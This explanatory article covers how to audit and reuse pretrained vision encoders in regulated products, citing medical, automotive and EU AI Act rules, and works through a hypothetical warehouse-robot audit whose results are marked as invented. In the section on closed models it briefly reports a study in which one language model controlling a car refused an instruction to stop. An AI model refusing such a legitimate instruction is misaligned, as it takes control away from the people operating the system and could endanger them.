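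The standard therefore makes the device maker responsible for the work. OpenRegulatory's *SOUP List (Software of Unknown Provenance)* sets out the relevant clauses, which require every maker to identify the SOUP in its device. If a software failure could injure someone, the maker must also specify what its device needs from each item, what hardware and software the item requires, and whether a fault in it could lead to a hazardous situation. MedDeviceGuide points out that the first specification covers what this device needs, which may be quite different from what the component does in general.

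The maker also has to review the supplier's published list of known faults. For an encoder, a representation audit could serve as that list. If the supplier has published nothing, the maker has little to review under this clause, so a badly documented encoder can seem to have fewer faults than it does.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends the car industry's standards to AI. Its introduction explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable level of risk. It calls for an assurance argument specific to each project. In ISO's final draft, transfer learning (starting from a model trained for another purpose) appears in an informative annex, which gives guidance but sets no requirements.

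The general requirements are still relevant to a pretrained encoder. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) applies them to a detector of British road signs. The developer has to define the range of inputs that the AI system will receive, and tell the people responsible for the whole vehicle about any part of that range in which the system doesn't meet its safety requirements. The developer also has to test the components that can run alone, and then test the integrated system even if those components pass.

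In Hawkins's example, the developers start from a network used in an autonomous truck because they judge the driving scenes "sufficiently similar". The same judgement went wrong on Ariane 5, but a mistake does less harm here because the developers train the network further and then test it on new pictures, including hazy ones, against a fixed accuracy target. A frozen encoder gets no further training that could correct a mistake, so the tests matter more.

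A general-purpose encoder also has no target error rate to meet. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The maker of a general-purpose encoder can't do this, because the acceptable rate depends on the product that uses the encoder.

| Standard | What the supplier states | What the integrator must check |
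|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, element out of context | Assumptions of use and environment, safety analyses, safety manual | That every assumption holds in the actual vehicle |
| IEC 62304, SOUP | Possibly nothing beyond a version and a list of known faults | What the device needs from the component, and whether its faults could cause harm |
| ISO/PAS 8800, AI components | The inputs covered, and where the component falls short | That the component meets its targets alone and in the integrated system |

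### What suppliers owe builders under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider of a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants or analyses medical scans. A company that sells such a system under its own name is responsible for it, including any encoder that another company made.

Article 25 requires a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

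These duties don't apply yet because an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them and most other rules for high-risk systems. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the later date covers products in Section A of the Act's Annex I, which include medical devices.

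Article 53 covers general-purpose models, and the amendment did not postpone it. Since 2 August 2025, makers of new general-purpose models have had to give documentation to companies that intend to build on them. Makers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The documentation must give builders a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and information about the training data. It doesn't require test results on particular distinctions, such as left versus right, so a maker could provide every listed item without mentioning that its model confuses the two. Open-source models are exempt from this duty unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

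| What the builder reuses | Written agreement for a high-risk system (Article 25) | Documentation for builders (Article 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder sold by a supplier | Yes | Only if it counts as a general-purpose model |
| Free, open-source encoder | No, unless it counts as a general-purpose model | No, unless it is a general-purpose model with systemic risk |
| Closed general-purpose model | Yes | Yes |
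| Open-source general-purpose model | Yes | Only with systemic risk |

An encoder such as CLIP probably doesn't count as a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act, because it produces only vectors. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use the ability to generate language, images or video as one sign of such a model. The Act therefore gives builders the least help with free encoders, the components they reuse most often.

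According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the amendment moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, so AI in machines comes under the EU's Machinery Regulation instead of directly under the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Commission still has to write the AI requirements into that regulation. Until it does, manufacturers can rely on standards developed for the AI Act, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. To get information from its encoder's supplier, the maker of a warehouse robot would do better to put the request in the purchase contract than to count on Article 25.

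### When the encoder is inside a closed model

A company that uses a closed model over the internet can send it pictures and read its answers, but can't inspect the encoder's vectors. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for carmakers that want to use language models. Because carmakers have so little access to the model's internals, it matters more which model they choose and how they monitor its behaviour in use. The researchers tested four models in a system that controls a car from spoken commands. One model refused an instruction to stop, and some took many seconds to respond, which is far too slow for steering.

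The builder can still run paired pictures through the whole model. If the model reliably answers correctly for both pictures in each pair, the encoder must be passing on the difference. If it fails, the cause could be anywhere, though changing the input can narrow it down. If enlarging a crop of the picture fixes the answer, the original was probably too small or too cluttered. If the model still fails after the builder describes the picture in words, the language model is at least part of the problem.

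The builder should ask the supplier to run the builder's pictures through the encoder and share the probe results, or to let an outside auditor do so under a confidentiality agreement. Auditing an open model from the same company is a poor substitute, because the builder cannot check that the two encoders match. The builder should also stay on one version of the model where the supplier allows it, and repeat the paired tests after every update. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the product needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model, such as a separate sensor that can stop the machine.

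### An audit for a warehouse robot

A hypothetical robot drives through a warehouse, follows arrows on signs and counts the boxes on pallets. Its makers plan to use an open, frozen encoder with a connector and a small language model. All the results below are invented.

The auditors start with the robot's task, which is to tell left arrows from right ones, notice when a red cross over an arrow closes the route, and count up to 12 boxes. A misread arrow could send the robot against the traffic in a one-way aisle, while a wrong count only makes a stock record inaccurate. The makers therefore decide in advance to accept at most one misread arrow in 1,000 and one wrong count in 100.

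The auditors also write down the conditions the robot will work in. It must read an arrow 20 centimetres wide from 8 metres away, on plain floors and on floors with slanted hazard stripes. At that distance, its camera covers a width of 16 metres with 1,280 pixels, so the arrow is 16 pixels wide. Scaling the picture down to the encoder's 336 pixels leaves the arrow about 4 pixels wide. An audit with large, clear arrows would leave out these conditions, just as the tests of Ariane's software left out Ariane 5's flight path.

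Next, they choose to examine the patch tokens from the second-to-last layer rather than the pooled embedding, because the connector will receive those tokens.

They then photograph matched pairs in 12 warehouses. For each arrow, they turn the sign round and take the picture again. Mirroring the photograph would be easier, but it would also mirror the shelves, and a probe might learn to detect those instead. They use each combination of arrow direction and stripe direction equally often. To vary the number of boxes, they add or remove one. They also photograph some scenes twice without changing anything, to measure how much the vectors vary anyway.

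The auditors train two probes for each distinction on pictures from eight warehouses and test them on pictures from the other four. One is a linear probe on the average of the tokens, and the other is a more flexible probe that learns which tokens to weight. The makers then assemble a prototype and give it the same test pictures. The table shows pair accuracy. Guessing would score 25% for the arrows and the cross, and under 1% for the counts.

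| Distinction | Linear probe | Flexible probe | Prototype | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow direction from 8 m | 24% | 26% | 25% | Missing |
| Number of boxes | 31% | 95% | 38% | Hard to read |
| Arrow direction from 3 m, striped floor | 52% | 54% | 51% | Distorted |
| Red cross or no cross | 98% | 98% | 60% | Present but unused |
| Arrow direction from 3 m, plain floor | 99% | 100% | 100% | No defect found |

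The auditors can reasonably treat the direction of distant arrows as missing from the vectors when the arrow is only 4 pixels wide. At that size, two probes failed, and turning the sign moved the vectors no further than photographing the same scene twice did. The failed probes alone would not prove that the direction is missing. When the auditors instead give the encoder a crop at the camera's full resolution, the arrow stays 16 pixels wide and the flexible probe gets 97% of the pairs right.

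On striped floors, the flexible probe reads 99% of arrows correctly when the stripes slant the way the arrow points, and 55% when they slant the other way. The training pictures were balanced so that stripe direction did not predict arrow direction, so the probe should not have learned this link from them. The auditors conclude that the encoder's output mixes stripe direction with arrow direction, at least for the probes they tried.

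Each finding calls for a different action.

| Finding | Action | System test still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Change the input, add another source of information, or choose another encoder | The repaired system on the same pairs, under real conditions |
| Hard to read | Use other tokens, or train a better connector and language model | Whether the new reader works on new sites and pictures |
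| Distorted | Balance the training data, add an independent source, or exclude the cases that mislead | Each misleading condition separately, since an average would hide it |
| Present but unused | Train the later parts on the task, or attach the successful probe as a separate detector | Whether the system now acts on the information |
| No defect found | Keep the encoder and continue | Everything the product must do, at the failure rate it can tolerate |

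The robot's makers crop the picture around each sign and train the connector and language model on counted pallets. They run the linear probe for red crosses as a separate detector, which adds almost no computation because the encoder has already computed the vectors. They find no reliable fix for the stripes, so they require warehouses to keep the floor plain around every sign. That rule becomes an assumption of use, and someone has to inspect each site to check that it is met.

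### How many trials are enough

A perfect score in the system test doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 300 trials, the upper limit p is 0.99%, so a failure rate of about 1% remains possible. This meets the makers' target for counting boxes. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the makers would then need 473 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%. Their target for arrows, 0.1%, requires 2,995 trials without a failure.

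The trials must also be independent and resemble the robot's real work. Three hundred video frames of one arrow are closer to one trial than to 300. A robot that passes the same 40 signs all week can record thousands of readings, but if every sign is clean and well lit, those readings provide little evidence of how well it would read a dirty sign in another building. The makers therefore spread their 2,995 trials over many signs, sites and times of day, and keep the training pictures out of the test.

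Even a 0.1% error rate may be too high. If 50 robots each read 400 arrows a day, they misread 20 of the 20,000. The makers add a map of the permitted directions and have the robot stop when the sign and the map differ. If this check catches 95% of the misreadings, about one a day gets through. That estimate assumes that map errors are unrelated to sign-reading errors, and the makers have to test this assumption on the finished robot.

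They decide to reuse the encoder on these conditions: the exact file and image preparation that the auditors tested, patch tokens from the second-to-last layer, crops at full resolution, arrows at least 16 pixels wide, and plain floors around the signs. Suppose a forklift company with the same camera wants to rely on this audit, but it needs to read the arrows from 15 metres. Each arrow would be about 9 pixels wide, below the 16-pixel minimum, so the company would have to repeat the arrow tests. It could keep the encoder results for counting boxes if its pallets appear the same size in its images as the pallets in the audit, but it would still have to test counting on its own finished system.
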